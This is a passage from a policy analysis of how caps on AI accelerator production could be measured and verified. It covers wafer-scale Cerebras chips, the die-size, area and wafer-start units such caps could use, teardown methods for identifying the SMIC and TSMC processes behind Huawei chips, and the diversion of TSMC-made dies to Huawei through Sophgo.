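The newest EUV machines have a higher numerical aperture (NA), meaning their optics collect light from a wider range of angles. ASML, the Dutch company that builds them, states on its *TWINSCAN EXE* product page that they print features 1.7 times smaller than standard EUV machines can. But light hits the mask at a shallower angle in these machines, so the incoming light could interfere with the reflected light. To prevent this, ASML's optics shrink the pattern eightfold in one direction and the usual fourfold in the other. One exposure therefore covers only 26 by 16.5 mm, or 429 mm².

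A die of the H100's size would need two exposures for every high-NA layer, and the fab would have to join the two halves precisely, a process called stitching. Zachary Levinson of the chip-design software company Synopsys estimates that a 2 nm misalignment between the masks distorts critical features by at least 10 percent. Designers can keep circuits away from the seam and route wires over it in another layer, but this can lower clock speed and raise power use by up to 3 percent each. Stitching also slows one planned machine from 190 wafers per hour to 160, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*.

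Intel already uses high-NA machines for some layers of its laptop processors. ASML (2026) reports that Intel's foundry customers can fit their designs into the smaller field or have Intel stitch them. The Next Web's *TSMC backs ASML’s plan for bigger masks* reports that TSMC intends to use the machines in volume from 2030 with today's masks. Larger masks, which would allow full-size dies again, are not expected to be ready for advanced production until 2033.

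The smaller exposure field of high-NA EUV machines would complicate any cap that applied only to dies above a certain size, such as 600 mm². If Nvidia chose unstitched dies in the early 2030s, its newest chips would fall below that threshold even if the policy stayed the same. SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, so it would keep the full field on every layer and could still print dies above the threshold.

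### One processor from most of a wafer

Chipmakers normally separate the dies on a wafer by sawing away the scribe lines, the narrow strips between them. Cerebras instead worked with TSMC to run wires across these strips. TSMC prints 84 identical tiles, and WikiChip Fuse's *A Look at Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* describes how overlapping exposures join the wires at the tiles' edges, so that one grid of connections covers all the tiles.

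Lal, in *Cerebras WSE-3*, an independent reconstruction, gives the layout as 12 by 7 tiles of 17 by 30 mm each on a square of 215 by 215 mm. That leaves gaps of about 1 mm, consistent with the report by Cadence, another design software company, that the wires between tiles are shorter than 1 mm. (The square's diagonal is 304 mm, so its corners fall just outside the 300 mm wafer.)

Joining these tiles is easier than stitching a high-NA layer. steve.blog's *Cerebras AI Wafer* (2026) notes that only the upper metal layers connect the tiles, and alignment there can be less exact. Each tile also has its own clock, which makes the processor "almost like a wafer-scale multi-chip module".

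Defects are a bigger obstacle. Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) assumes 0.1 defects per cm² for TSMC's 5nm process, or an average of 46 per wafer-scale processor. By the Poisson formula, the chance that a processor has no defects is e^(−46), or about 1 in 10²⁰.

To limit the area lost to defects, Cerebras divided the processor into about 970,000 cores of roughly 0.05 mm² each, with a network that can route data around a dead core and bring in a spare. Forty-six defects then disable only about 2 mm². Cerebras compares this with 72 dies the size of an H100, which would have 59 defects in total. Each defect would disable a core of about 6 mm², for a total loss of about 360 mm².

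The comparison is too favourable to Cerebras. It assumes that cores fill the whole GPU die, although Cerebras concedes that other circuits may take up as much as half of it. It also ignores clusters of defects, which could disable an entire wafer-scale processor. Cerebras switches off far more cores than the defects require. It leaves 7 percent of its cores idle, with 900,000 active, compared with 8 percent idle on the H100 (12 of 144).

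Wafer-scale processors also needed new ways to deliver power and cooling. A circuit board does not have enough copper to carry the current sideways to the middle of a wafer, so Cerebras delivers power perpendicular to the wafer's surface. It delivers cooling water the same way.

### Peak speed and die area

The current design, the Wafer Scale Engine 3 (WSE-3), came out in March 2024. According to Cerebras (2024), it has 4 trillion transistors made on TSMC's 5nm process, 44 GB of SRAM and a peak speed of 125 quadrillion operations per second. Cerebras (2026) announced a successor in August 2026, the WSE-3 Turbo, with the same area and number of transistors but twice the speed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the Turbo uses the same base silicon but runs at a higher clock speed, which is possible because a new system design can deliver twice as much power to the wafer.

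Neither peak speed belongs in the TPP formula. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the WSE-3 figure refers to sparse 16-bit calculations and that Cerebras has published no dense equivalent. There are two ways to estimate one:

- xpu.pub (2024) reports that Cerebras's figure includes a tenfold multiple for sparsity. The dense speed would then be 12,500 trillion operations per second, and the TPP 12,500 × 16 = 200,000.
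- Gwennap, in *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture*, gives the previous model, the WSE-2, a speed of 7,500 trillion, which appears to be a dense figure. Cerebras says that the WSE-3 is twice as fast, which implies 15,000 trillion and a TPP of 240,000.

The higher estimate is more plausible. The Next Platform reports that each core in the WSE-3 can process eight 16-bit numbers at a time, up from four in the WSE-2. If each number accounts for two operations per clock cycle, the WSE-2 would need a clock of 1.1 GHz to reach 7,500 trillion operations per second. The lower estimate would mean the clock fell to 0.87 GHz in the WSE-3, but The Next Platform guesses that it rose by about 5 percent.

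| Processor | Logic area (mm²) | TPP | TPP per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 46,225 | 200,000–240,000 | 4.3–5.2 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 Turbo | 46,225 | 400,000–480,000 | 8.7–10.4 |
| Nvidia H100 | 814 | 15,832 | 19.4 |

The H100, WSE-3 and Turbo are made on processes from the same family, but the H100 has about four times the TPP per mm² of the WSE-3 and about twice that of the Turbo. If a cap used Cerebras's sparse figures, the Turbo would reach 87 TPP per mm², slightly more than Rubin, which is made on a much denser process. The actual benefit of sparsity depends on the data, and The Next Platform puts it between twofold and tenfold.

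Most of the WSE-3's 4 trillion transistors store data. Its 44 GB of SRAM uses 2.4 trillion of them, with one error-correction bit per byte and six transistors per bit, a figure steve.blog also calculates. This memory would cover at least a quarter of the processor at the 34 megabits per square millimetre that WikiChip estimates for TSMC's N5.

The WSE-3, which was the largest AI processor on the market, falls in the strictest category of the US export rules because its TPP is far above 4,800. Its performance density of 4.3 to 5.2 would not be enough on its own, since it is above the 3.2 at which the lower tier starts but below the 5.92 that applies to the strictest category.

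### Counting the same silicon in different ways

Cerebras sells the Turbo in the CS-4, a rack-sized system with three wafers. The CS-4's logic area is close to that of an Nvidia rack with 72 Rubins, so comparing the two systems shows how much a cap's effect depends on its unit. The table uses the dense estimates for Cerebras and the link bandwidth from Gear Live for Nvidia.

| | Cerebras CS-4 | Nvidia rack with 72 Rubins |
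|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 3 | 72 |
| Largest logic die (mm²) | 46,225 | about 850 |
| Accelerator logic area (mm²) | 138,675 | about 122,000 |
| TPP (millions) | 1.2–1.4 | 10.1 |
| Fast memory (GB) | 132 | 20,700 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 129,600 | about 1,600 |
| Link bandwidth (TB/s) | 160,500 | 260 |

#### Chip counts

A cap on the number of accelerators would strongly favour wafer-scale processors. A thousand Turbos have a combined TPP of 400 to 480 million, compared with 140 million for a thousand Rubins.

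In January 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement under which Cerebras will supply 750 megawatts of computing capacity through 2028. The WSE-2's system draws up to 23 kW, and Cerebras says the WSE-3 needs no more. The Turbo receives twice as much. At 23 to 46 kW each, 750 megawatts would power 16,000 to 33,000 wafers. That is less than one percent of the 5.9 million accelerators Nvidia makes in 2026, but the wafers contain 0.75 to 1.5 billion mm² of silicon, between about half and all of the logic area in Huawei's 2026 accelerators.

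#### Limits per die

A cap could count only dies above a certain size, on the theory that AI accelerators use unusually large dies. With a threshold of 800 mm², the H100 would count but the Ascend 910C and 950 would not. Designers could also replace one large die with several smaller ones to stay under the threshold. A WSE-3 Turbo would count as one large die, the same as an H100, although it has 25 to 30 times the TPP.

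The result also depends on how the treaty defines a die. If a die is a piece sawn from the wafer, the WSE-3 is one die. If it is the area printed in one exposure, the WSE-3 is 84 dies of about 550 mm² each, and a threshold of 600 mm² would not cover any of them.

Banning dies above the reticle limit would not help either. It would affect only wafer-scale processors, and their buyers could switch to GPUs, which deliver more TPP per square millimetre.

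#### Total area

A cap on total area avoids these problems because the total is the same whether the silicon is cut into smaller dies or left whole. A CS-4 would use 13 percent more of the allowance than the Nvidia rack.

But the cap doesn't account for bandwidth, the main reason to build a wafer-scale processor. The CS-4 reads its memory about 80 times as fast as the Nvidia rack does. Cerebras claims that this lets the CS-4 generate answers up to 30 times as fast for each user as GPU systems, though Gear Live points out that Cerebras does not name those systems. The gap in link bandwidth is less meaningful because Cerebras's figure covers wiring inside the wafers, while Nvidia's 260 TB/s covers connections between chips and leaves out the fast wiring inside its dies.

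The area cap also counts SRAM on the wafer but not HBM beside a GPU. A model with one trillion one-byte parameters fits in the memory of four Rubins, which use 6,800 mm² of the allowance. Holding it in on-wafer SRAM would take 23 Cerebras wafers, or more than a million mm². Cerebras can instead keep the model in external memory, which the cap would not count, and send it to the wafer in parts, but that gives up some speed.

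Cerebras therefore has a reason to move memory off the wafer, and a cap would strengthen that reason. Tom's Hardware reports that Cerebras plans to stack DRAM on its processor and reduce the processor's area two generations from now. A logic-only cap would not count the stacked DRAM.

#### Wafer starts

Each WSE-3 uses one wafer, so a cap on wafer starts would directly limit the number of processors. The processor covers 65 percent of the wafer. Complete H100-sized dies cover more, 58,608 mm² by Cerebras's count, but some of those dies fail. If fewer than 79 percent work, the wafer-scale design yields more usable silicon per wafer, assuming the wafer-scale processor itself works.

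This advantage would matter most to a fab with low yields. At 0.26 defects per cm², the rate implied by Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's phone chip, the Poisson formula gives about 20,000 mm² of good silicon from a wafer of 400 mm² dies. A wafer-scale processor with Cerebras's small cores would have about 120 defects and lose 6 mm² to them, so it could provide 2.3 times as much good silicon.

A wafer-scale processor would also need no HBM, the component that limits Huawei's output. If SMIC made copies of the WSE-3 on the 7,000 wafers a month that Morgan Stanley forecasts, it would produce 84,000 processors a year. With TPP reduced in proportion to N+3's lower transistor density, they would provide 0.9 to 1.0 million H100-equivalents, about as much as Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026. SMIC would first have to solve the wiring, power and cooling problems that Cerebras and TSMC solved together,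 and N+3's larger memory cells would leave less room for arithmetic. A wafer-start cap would count these processors as 84,000 wafers, the same as if the wafers were filled with Ascend dies. An area cap would count them as 3.9 billion mm², 2.7 times the logic area of Huawei's 2026 accelerators.

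## Finding a chip's process node by taking it apart

Node weights and density thresholds work only if an inspector knows which process made each die, and producers often keep this secret. Huawei's newest phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, has two stacked dies. Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, attributes the compute die to SMIC's N+3 process and the cache die to N+2, but adds that neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝* that each die measures about 121 mm². Weighted by density relative to N+3, the two dies would count as 220 mm² if the attribution is right and 241 mm² if both were made on N+3.

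Laboratories can check a chip's claimed process node and manufacturer with a teardown, in which they take the chip apart and image it. Teardowns are good for placing a chip in a node class such as 7nm and usually good for identifying the foundry. They rarely establish which factory made the chip, or when.

### What each step can establish

A laboratory starts with X-rays because they leave the package intact. It combines images from many angles into a three-dimensional model, which lets analysts count and measure the dies. Ahmad and Wagner did this with the memory in one version of Huawei's Mate 80 phone. The package markings pointed to the Chinese maker CXMT, and the die dimensions fit the known density of CXMT's G4 process, about 0.3 gigabits per square millimetre. Analysts can therefore use X-rays to measure the die area that a cap would limit, but not to see individual transistors.

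Next, technicians remove the package, usually with heat, acid or polishing, and record the markings. A code on the package often gives the week of packaging, and the die carries a label from its designer. According to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s GFCV120 SMIC 7nm (N+2) FinFET Process*, the Kirin 9000S of 2023 has the label "Hi36A0 GFCV120", and its GFCV number differs from those of the earlier, TSMC-made Kirin 9000 chips. Markings help an analyst find the right design in a database, but they are weak evidence if the producer wants to mislead, because the producer decides what to print.

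Technicians then strip away the wiring and photograph the blocks of circuits underneath. The die's total area is little help in identifying the process. TechInsights measured 107 mm² for the Kirin 9000S, only 2 percent more than the 105 mm² of the Kirin 9000. SMIC made the 9000S on N+2, while TSMC made the 9000 on N5. The two chips' floorplans differed, partly because Huawei had switched to its own processor and graphics cores.

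Block areas are more informative when a designer carries a block over from one chip to the next. Huawei's Kirin 9030, from late 2025, is almost exactly as large as its predecessor, the 9020. But its fastest core is 21 percent smaller, not counting the core's private cache, and each graphics unit is 28 percent smaller even though Huawei added hardware to it. Such large reductions suggest a new process, but they cannot show which one, because better layouts also save area.

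To measure the transistors, the laboratory cuts very thin slices out of the die and images them with a transmission electron microscope. A slice across the fins shows their shape and spacing, the cell height and the even-numbered wiring layers (numbered upwards from M0). A slice across the gates shows the gate pitch and the odd-numbered layers. Together the slices provide the dimensions for the Bohr formula.

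The microscope's electron beam also makes atoms emit X-rays, whose energies reveal which elements are present. Ahmad and Wagner used this analysis when they looked for logic cells in the Kirin 9030's graphics units. One slice showed rows with three fins of one type and five of the other, which looked like an unusual set of logic cells. The elemental analysis showed that they had cut into a memory block next to the logic. Without it, an analyst might have mistaken the memory for an unusual logic cell library.

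Some laboratories also test single transistors electrically. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, n+2) Transistor Characterization Analysis* covers transistors in one processor core of a chip from a retail phone. These tests measure how well the transistors conduct and switch, which cannot be read from a density figure.

Finally, analysts compare the measurements with those of known processes. The quality of their collection of earlier teardowns limits how accurately they can identify the node.

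### SemiAnalysis's study of the Kirin 9030

In June 2026, Ahmad and Wagner published the most detailed free account of a recent Chinese process. They took apart a Kirin 9030, a die of about 140 mm² from a Mate 80 phone, and, for comparison, MediaTek's Helio G99, a 29 mm² chip for cheap phones that TSMC makes on N6. Like the SMIC process used for the Kirin, N6 is a late version of a 7nm process, but TSMC could use the Western equipment that export controls deny to SMIC. MediaTek used N6's dense cells to save money, so the comparison is between dense cells in both chips.

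The table gives their main results. The values for N+2 follow from the percentage changes they report between N+2 and N+3.

| Feature | SMIC N+3 | SMIC N+2 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch (nm) | 30–32 | not given | 34 |
| Fin height relative to width | about 9.5 | not given | 7.8 |
| Gate pitch (nm) | 57 | 63 | 57 |
| Cell height (nm) | 228 | 252 | 240 |
| M0 wire pitch (nm) | 32.5 | 40 | about 40 |
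| M1 wire pitch (nm) | 38 | 42 | 57 |
| M2 wire pitch (nm) | 40 | 42 | about 40 |
| M3 wire pitch (nm) | 44 | 44 | about 40 |
| M1 wires per gate | 3 for every 2 | 3 for every 2 | 1 for every 1 |
| Density (MTr/mm²) | 113.4 | about 93 | 107.7 |

N+3 and N6 have the same gate pitch, so N+3 is 5 percent denser only because its cells are shorter. SMIC saved some height by placing each gate's electrical contact directly above the transistor, while TSMC places it to the side on N6. Ahmad and Wagner found the same cell height in all three types of processor core they cut.

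The spacing of the fins also revealed how SMIC had patterned them. In the processor cores, the distance between pairs of fins alternated between 78 and 88 nm, which could have come from an unusual scheme with two different line spacings. The fins in the memory cells had a more complex pattern. Neither pattern alone would have been enough to identify the scheme, but a single scheme explained both. SMIC prints lines 128 nm apart and doubles them twice, which gives a 32 nm grid across the whole die.

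N+3's fins are also taller and narrower than N6's, and their tops are less rounded, with a radius of about 2 nm compared with 2.8 nm. Ahmad and Wagner caution that these measurements come from "a handful of cuts" and that the absolute values are approximate. They are more confident in the relative differences, which were consistent.

Ahmad and Wagner's images cover very little of the chip. Many of the close-ups are 562.5 nm wide, enough for about ten gates or two and a half rows of cells, on a die roughly 12 mm across. They note that wiring layers M4 to M11 might have other pitches in places they did not sample. The die could also contain a second set of logic cells that they missed. The memory cell they measured was a large type with eight transistors, so they had to estimate the size of the densest type.

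Small errors matter when two processes are this close. If the measured gate pitch and cell height of N+3 were both 2 percent too small, its true density would be about 109 MTr/mm², barely above N6's. The study is therefore stronger evidence that N+3 belongs in N6's class than that it is denser than N6. Measuring both chips in the same laboratory helps, because an error in the microscope's scale would affect both. Node weights would lose this advantage if different laboratories measured different processes. A 4 percent error in a node weight, applied to a cap of 1.43 billion mm², amounts to 57 million mm², enough silicon for about 71,000 Ascend 950s.

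The comparison with N+2 is less reliable. SemiAnalysis used another analyst's die photographs of the Kirin 9020 and had not taken one apart itself, so its N+2 dimensions may also come from elsewhere. The dimensions are consistent with each other, since a gate pitch of 63 nm and an M1 pitch of 42 nm give exactly three wires for every two gates. But this does not settle the disagreement with TechInsights over N+2's gate pitch.

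### Node class

A node class is partly a matter of convention, as shown by MinerVa, the Bitcoin-mining chip that revealed SMIC's N+1 process in 2022. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* cautiously stated that SMIC "appears to have used 7nm technology". Tom's Hardware's *China's SMIC Shipping 7nm Chips, Reportedly Copied TSMC's Tech* quoted a stronger assessment from TechInsights, that the first images suggested "a close copy" of TSMC's process.

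TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* confirmed the 7nm label after further measurements and reported many similarities with TSMC's process. Jones disputed that SMIC had simply copied TSMC's process, because N+1 combined its loose pitches with some layout techniques more advanced than those in TSMC's first 7nm process.

Its pitches alone would make N+1 a 10nm process. TechInsights classified it as 7nm because of the height and width of its cells, according to Clarke's *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights*. Both classifications are defensible, and the same ambiguity explains why N+3 has been called both 7nm and 5nm. A treaty that relied on measured density would avoid this argument but would still have to specify the formula for calculating density.

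MinerVa was also an easy chip to make. TechInsights thought Bitcoin mining was less sensitive to variation between transistors than other uses, and its first notice described scaled memory cells as something SMIC might still achieve. The chip therefore showed that SMIC could print dense logic, but not that it could make a large accelerator with a lot of cache.

TechInsights took a day to do its first analysis of the Kirin 9000S in 2023. Initial measurements showed that the chip was more advanced than SMIC's 14nm process but had larger features than a 5nm chip. The team then measured the gate, fin and lower wiring pitches and concluded that the process was 7nm-class. Narrowing the range this way works well when the candidate processes are a full generation apart.

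Teardowns have also corrected rumours. In May 2025 Huawei launched a folding laptop with a new processor, the Kirin X90, and some observers speculated that SMIC had made it on a 5nm-class N+3 process. TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) found that the process was N+2, the same one used for chips in Huawei's phones since 2023.

TechInsights then inferred that SMIC probably could not yet run a 5nm-equivalent process at scale. This conclusion was weaker, because Huawei might have chosen an older process for this laptop. Less than six months later, TechInsights confirmed that the Kirin 9030 was an N+3 chip. Fabs take months to finish a wafer, so SMIC may have been running N+3 wafers soon after the laptop teardown, or even at the time. A teardown of one product can prove that a foundry has a process, but not that it lacks a newer one.

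### Foundry

Gate pitch and cell height are not enough to distinguish N+3 from N6. The gate pitches are identical, the M2 pitches are about the same, and the cell heights differ by only 12 nm. Four other features separate the two processes more clearly:

- The number of M1 wires per gate, three for every two on N+3 and one for each on N6
- The M0 pitch, which requires quadruple patterning on N+3 but only double patterning on N6
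- The position of the gate contact
- The shape of the fins

These features depend on the foundry's design rules, machines and recipes, so a chip designer cannot easily change them. The ratio of M1 wires to gates is the easiest to use because a laboratory can count both in an image, and an error in the microscope's scale does not affect the count.

The ratio alone is still not enough to identify SMIC. Ahmad and Wagner list several other processes with three M1 wires for every two gates, including Samsung's 4nm and 3nm families and TSMC's N7+ and N5 family. Huawei was the only customer for N7+, which TSMC used for the original Ascend 910. An inspector who found this ratio in an older 7nm-class Huawei chip could rule out TSMC's N6 but would also need the pitches and the fin shape to rule out N7+.

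Designers choose the upper wiring layers to suit the chip. Ahmad and Wagner write that even two phone processors on the same process can have very different upper layers. A difference in these layers therefore doesn't show that two chips came from different foundries, but a complete match is strong evidence that they came from the same one, especially if the designs are related.

A match of this kind showed that TSMC had made the Kirin 9006C, the 5nm chip in Huawei's Qingyun L540 laptop. Observers had speculated that SMIC made it. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* reports that the chip had the same process node and stack of wiring layers as the Kirin 9000, a TSMC-made chip that TechInsights had already analysed. The package was also similar, and its date code was week 35 of 2020, about the time US sanctions cut Huawei off from TSMC (Taipei Times, 2024). Distinguishing 5nm from 7nm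 would not have been enough to identify the foundry, because the observers were already right about the node class.

TechInsights' public summaries do not always explain how it identified a foundry. For the Kirin 9000S, the firm cites only "various identifying features on the die". An inspector would have to name the features so that the accused producer could respond.

### Factory and date

A process can run in more than one factory, and a successful transfer should leave few visible differences. Until recently, a match with N+3 meant that a chip came from SMIC. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese foundry group, Hua Hong, at the government's direction. If a treaty gave SMIC and Hua Hong separate quotas, a teardown might not show which quota a chip should count against.

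Dates are almost as difficult to establish. The date code on a package gives the date of packaging, and the wafer could be weeks or years older. A producer that stockpiled dies before a cap could package them after the cap took effect and give them new date codes. It could also print an old date code on a new chip to claim an exemption. A teardown would catch that only if the chip showed something too recent for the declared date, such as a process that did not exist then or memory from a later generation.

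### Teardowns as treaty evidence

Phones are much easier to obtain for teardowns than accelerators. Anyone could buy a Mate 60 Pro in 2023, but accelerators go mostly to data centres, whose owners have little reason to give one up to be destroyed. Even for products on sale, teardowns come late. SMIC began shipping MinerVa chips in July 2021, according to Tom's Hardware, about a year before TechInsights reported them.

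A state can also obstruct a foreign laboratory. Companies on China's unreliable entity list, for example, may not take part in imports or exports related to China. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports that Beijing extended a suspension of these measures by only two months for some of the 11 American entities it had listed in April 2025. A laboratory on the list would have to obtain Chinese chips through intermediaries, which would make it harder to prove where a sample came from.

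One chip may not represent a whole production run. Ahmad and Wagner bought several copies of the Mate 80's 16 GB version and found CXMT memory in some and Samsung memory in others. Huawei similarly used logic dies from both TSMC and SMIC in the Ascend 910B and 910C. If a second source supplies a share p of the chips and a laboratory takes apart n chips chosen at random, the probability of finding at least one from the second source is:

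probability = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 10 percent of the chips are of the kind a laboratory is looking for, a single teardown has a 10 percent chance of finding one, and the laboratory needs 29 teardowns for a 95 percent chance. At 2 percent, it needs 149. These figures assume that the inspector picks the chips at random. If the producer picks them, no number of teardowns is enough, because the producer can leave out the chips the laboratory is looking for.

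The most useful data is often not public. Jones did not publish the exact pitches of N+1 because TechInsights sells them, and Clarke noted that TechInsights' free documents did not mention the M1 pitch. For N+3, TechInsights reserves its density comparison with TSMC and Samsung for registered users, and SemiAnalysis put its analysis of materials and process steps behind a paywall. A government could buy these reports, but it would struggle to use them as evidence if the other side could not examine the images.

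The two firms also compete. SemiAnalysis built its laboratory to take on TechInsights, according to Tom's Hardware's *SemiAnalysis opens its own chip teardown lab*. In the laboratory's first public report, the Kirin 9030 study, SemiAnalysis repeatedly advertises custom teardowns and accuses TechInsights of underinvesting in equipment. The title is a question about whether SMIC's wire pitch is smaller than Intel's on the far more advanced 18A process, a comparison that SemiAnalysis itself calls cherry-picked. Striking results and fast ones both attract customers. But competition also has a benefit, since two rival laboratories independently identified the Kirin 9030's process as N+3.

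Both firms are North American, so China would probably not accept either as neutral. It could reasonably ask for its own laboratories to examine the same samples.

### A reference library and repeat sampling

The parties could agree on a reference library of chips from known factories, with images and measurements of each. TechInsights could identify the Kirin 9006C quickly because it already had the Kirin 9000 on file. The library would give every laboratory the same advantage, and each state could check the reference samples itself.

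Reference chips also show how far a laboratory's measurements can be from the accepted values. Ahmad and Wagner measured a fin pitch of 34 nm on the Helio G99, an N6 chip. The usual figure for TSMC's 7nm generation is 33 nm, and N6 did not change the pitches. The two also measured an M2 pitch of about 43 nm instead of 40, probably because the wires were sparse where they cut the chip. On an unfamiliar process, nobody outside the foundry would have noticed these deviations of 3 and 8 percent.

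For each process, the library would need at least the gate, fin and lower wiring pitches, the cell height in every cell library, the number of M1 wires per gate, the position of the gate contact and the memory cell sizes. It would also need several cuts from different parts of the die. It could leave out more sensitive details, such as the complete set of lithography masks reconstructed in TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*. Those masks would help a competitor far more than an inspector who only has to recognise N+3. Ahmad and Wagner recognised the process without assigning any layer to a particular type of lithography machine.

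Most repeat samples would not need a full analysis, which would keep the cost down. SMIC and TSMC have different cell libraries, so a designer has to lay out a chip again to move it from one to the other. Once a laboratory has analysed one chip of each version, it can usually sort further samples by their die photographs and use the electron microscope only on those that look different. This would not work for chips that Hua Hong made from SMIC's layout on SMIC's process. To tell those from SMIC's own, the laboratory would need reference samples from both companies' fabs, and even then the differences might be too small to measure.

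## TSMC-made dies in Huawei's Ascend chips

In October 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a logic die made by TSMC. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of US sanctions, but the die matched one TSMC was making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Later estimates put the number of these dies at two to three million, which is at least about as much logic silicon as Huawei's accelerators will use in 2026. A cap on die area would need a rule for whose allowance such dies count against, and in which year.

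### Orders, teardown and investigation

The US House Select Committee on China (2026) writes that Huawei used Sophgo as a front company in 2023 and 2024. Sophgo ordered the dies as if for its own products, then diverted them to Huawei.

After the teardown, TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo and notified the US government. Sophgo denied in October 2024 that it had any business relationship with Huawei. In November, the US Department of Commerce ordered TSMC to stop sending China chips of 7nm or more advanced designs that could be used for AI, according to a Reuters article in Claims Journal (2025). In January 2025, the department put Sophgo on the same trade blacklist as Huawei and then issued its foundry rule.

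The teardown does not show how the dies got from Sophgo to Huawei. Sophgo's denial could be literally true if an intermediary bought the dies and resold them.

In April 2025 two people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, because the rules allow fines of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions. TSMC said it was cooperating with the Commerce Department. Some later accounts treat the penalty as definite. Eight days after the Reuters article, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) wrote in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that TSMC "is being fined". In December the House Select Committee on China (2025) praised the department for holding TSMC accountable, but cited only Reuters. In a letter of August 2026 the committee again called the penalty "potential", and no fine or settlement seems to have become public by late November 2026. The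 final sum could be well below the maximum. Seagate settled for $300 million in 2023 after shipping Huawei over $1.1 billion worth of hard drives.

It is unclear how well the foundry rule has closed the gap since then. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in a Senate Banking Committee letter (2026) that the rule relied on a licence requirement that the government had stopped enforcing in May 2025. The House committee believed that TSMC had followed the rule anyway. After the new US rule of November 2026 took effect, UDN's *美國核准AI晶片銷陸引爆國會調查 台積電對陸先進製程訂單踩煞車* relayed a Reuters report that TSMC had told affected Chinese customers to suspend orders at 16nm and below unless they obtained US licences. TSMC did not comment on the report.

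### Two to three million dies

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the US think tank RAND, gave Reuters the figure of nearly three million. He said that TSMC had made that many chips matching Sophgo's design and that they had probably ended up with Huawei. Reuters does not explain how he counted them. A month earlier, CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* had reported a lower figure, citing unnamed government officials who said that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them.

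In April 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis put the number of TSMC-made dies at 2.9 million, from about $500 million worth of wafers. At 80 dies per wafer, that would take at least 36,000 wafers. In autumn 2024, the firm had thought that Huawei had obtained only thousands of advanced wafers through Sophgo and other designers, far fewer than the tens of thousands that SMIC had run for the 910B.

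The $500 million figure may not be independent evidence, because it is exactly half the penalty Reuters had just reported. The House committee's 2026 letter repeats the figure and cites SemiAnalysis.

The price provides a rough check on the number of dies. If $500 million bought at least 36,000 wafers, TSMC charged at most about $13,800 per wafer. At an assumed price of $10,000, the money would have bought 50,000 wafers with 4 million gross dies. The higher estimate would then require 72 percent of those dies to work, which is plausible for a mature TSMC process, especially if Huawei accepted dies with a few dead cores. The estimate of 2 million dies would require a yield of 50 percent, which is also possible. The price therefore supports the order of magnitude but is not enough to choose between Heim's figure and that of the officials.

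The diverted TSMC dies measure about 665 mm² each, so 2.9 million of them have a good die area of 1.93 billion mm², and 2 million have 1.33 billion mm². By Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei's accelerators for 2026 contain about 1.43 billion mm² of die area. In arithmetic speed, the diverted dies are equivalent to 0.8 to 1.2 million H100s before packaging losses.

The number of wafers SMIC would have needed to make the same dies depends on its yield. CSIS puts the yield at about 20 percent, while other published figures for Ascend dies range from 20 to 50 percent. The last column uses CSIS's figure of 20,000 wafers a month for SMIC's 7nm output.

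| SMIC yield | Wafers for 2 million dies | Wafers for 2.9 million dies | Months of SMIC's 7nm output (2.9 million dies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 125,000 | 181,000 | 9.1 |
| 30% | 83,000 | 121,000 | 6.0 |
| 40% | 62,500 | 91,000 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 72,500 | 3.6 |

The uncertainty about yield matters more than the uncertainty about the number of dies. If TSMC needed about 50,000 wafers to make these dies and SMIC would have needed 181,000, as in the table, each diverted TSMC wafer replaced more than three SMIC wafers. A cap on wafer starts that counted each diverted wafer as one wafer against China's limit would therefore have made diversion very attractive.

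### One model number, two foundries

The Ascend 910C, like the 910B, contained TSMC silicon. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues reported that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained 910Bs and 910Cs, and that all of them contained TSMC dies. According to the House committee's letter of December 2025, TechInsights found that October that the 910C's critical components came from TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix. (The committee's later letter dates TechInsights' findings for both chips to October 2024, apparently by mistake.)

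SMIC may still have made some of the dies. If laboratories had taken apart ten randomly chosen chips and found only TSMC dies, SMIC could still have supplied up to about a quarter of the total. The real samples were probably not random, since chips that reach Western laboratories may come from older batches. Patel and colleagues count dies from both foundries in Huawei's production.

SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 653,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2025, which would together contain 869 million mm² of logic dies. The model number does not show how much of that area SMIC made in Shanghai and how much TSMC made in Taiwan.

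Mistaking one foundry for the other would have little effect on node weights here, because the calculated densities of SMIC's N+2 and TSMC's N7 differ by only about 3 percent. If TSMC used N6, the error would be 16 percent. The foundry matters much more for determining whose allowance the dies use up.

The same mistake could be larger for other Huawei products. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC has also made a data-centre processor for Huawei on its 5nm process, and that Huawei gets network switch chips from TSMC through shell companies. A treaty body that assigned every new Huawei die to SMIC's 7nm class would give a 5nm processor made by TSMC too low a weight and attribute it to the wrong fab.

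### Whose allowance the dies use up

If a treaty capping AI logic had been in force in 2023, with an allowance for each state, it could have counted Sophgo's dies against the allowance of the state where the fab is located, the buyer of record's state, or the final holder's state.

#### The maker

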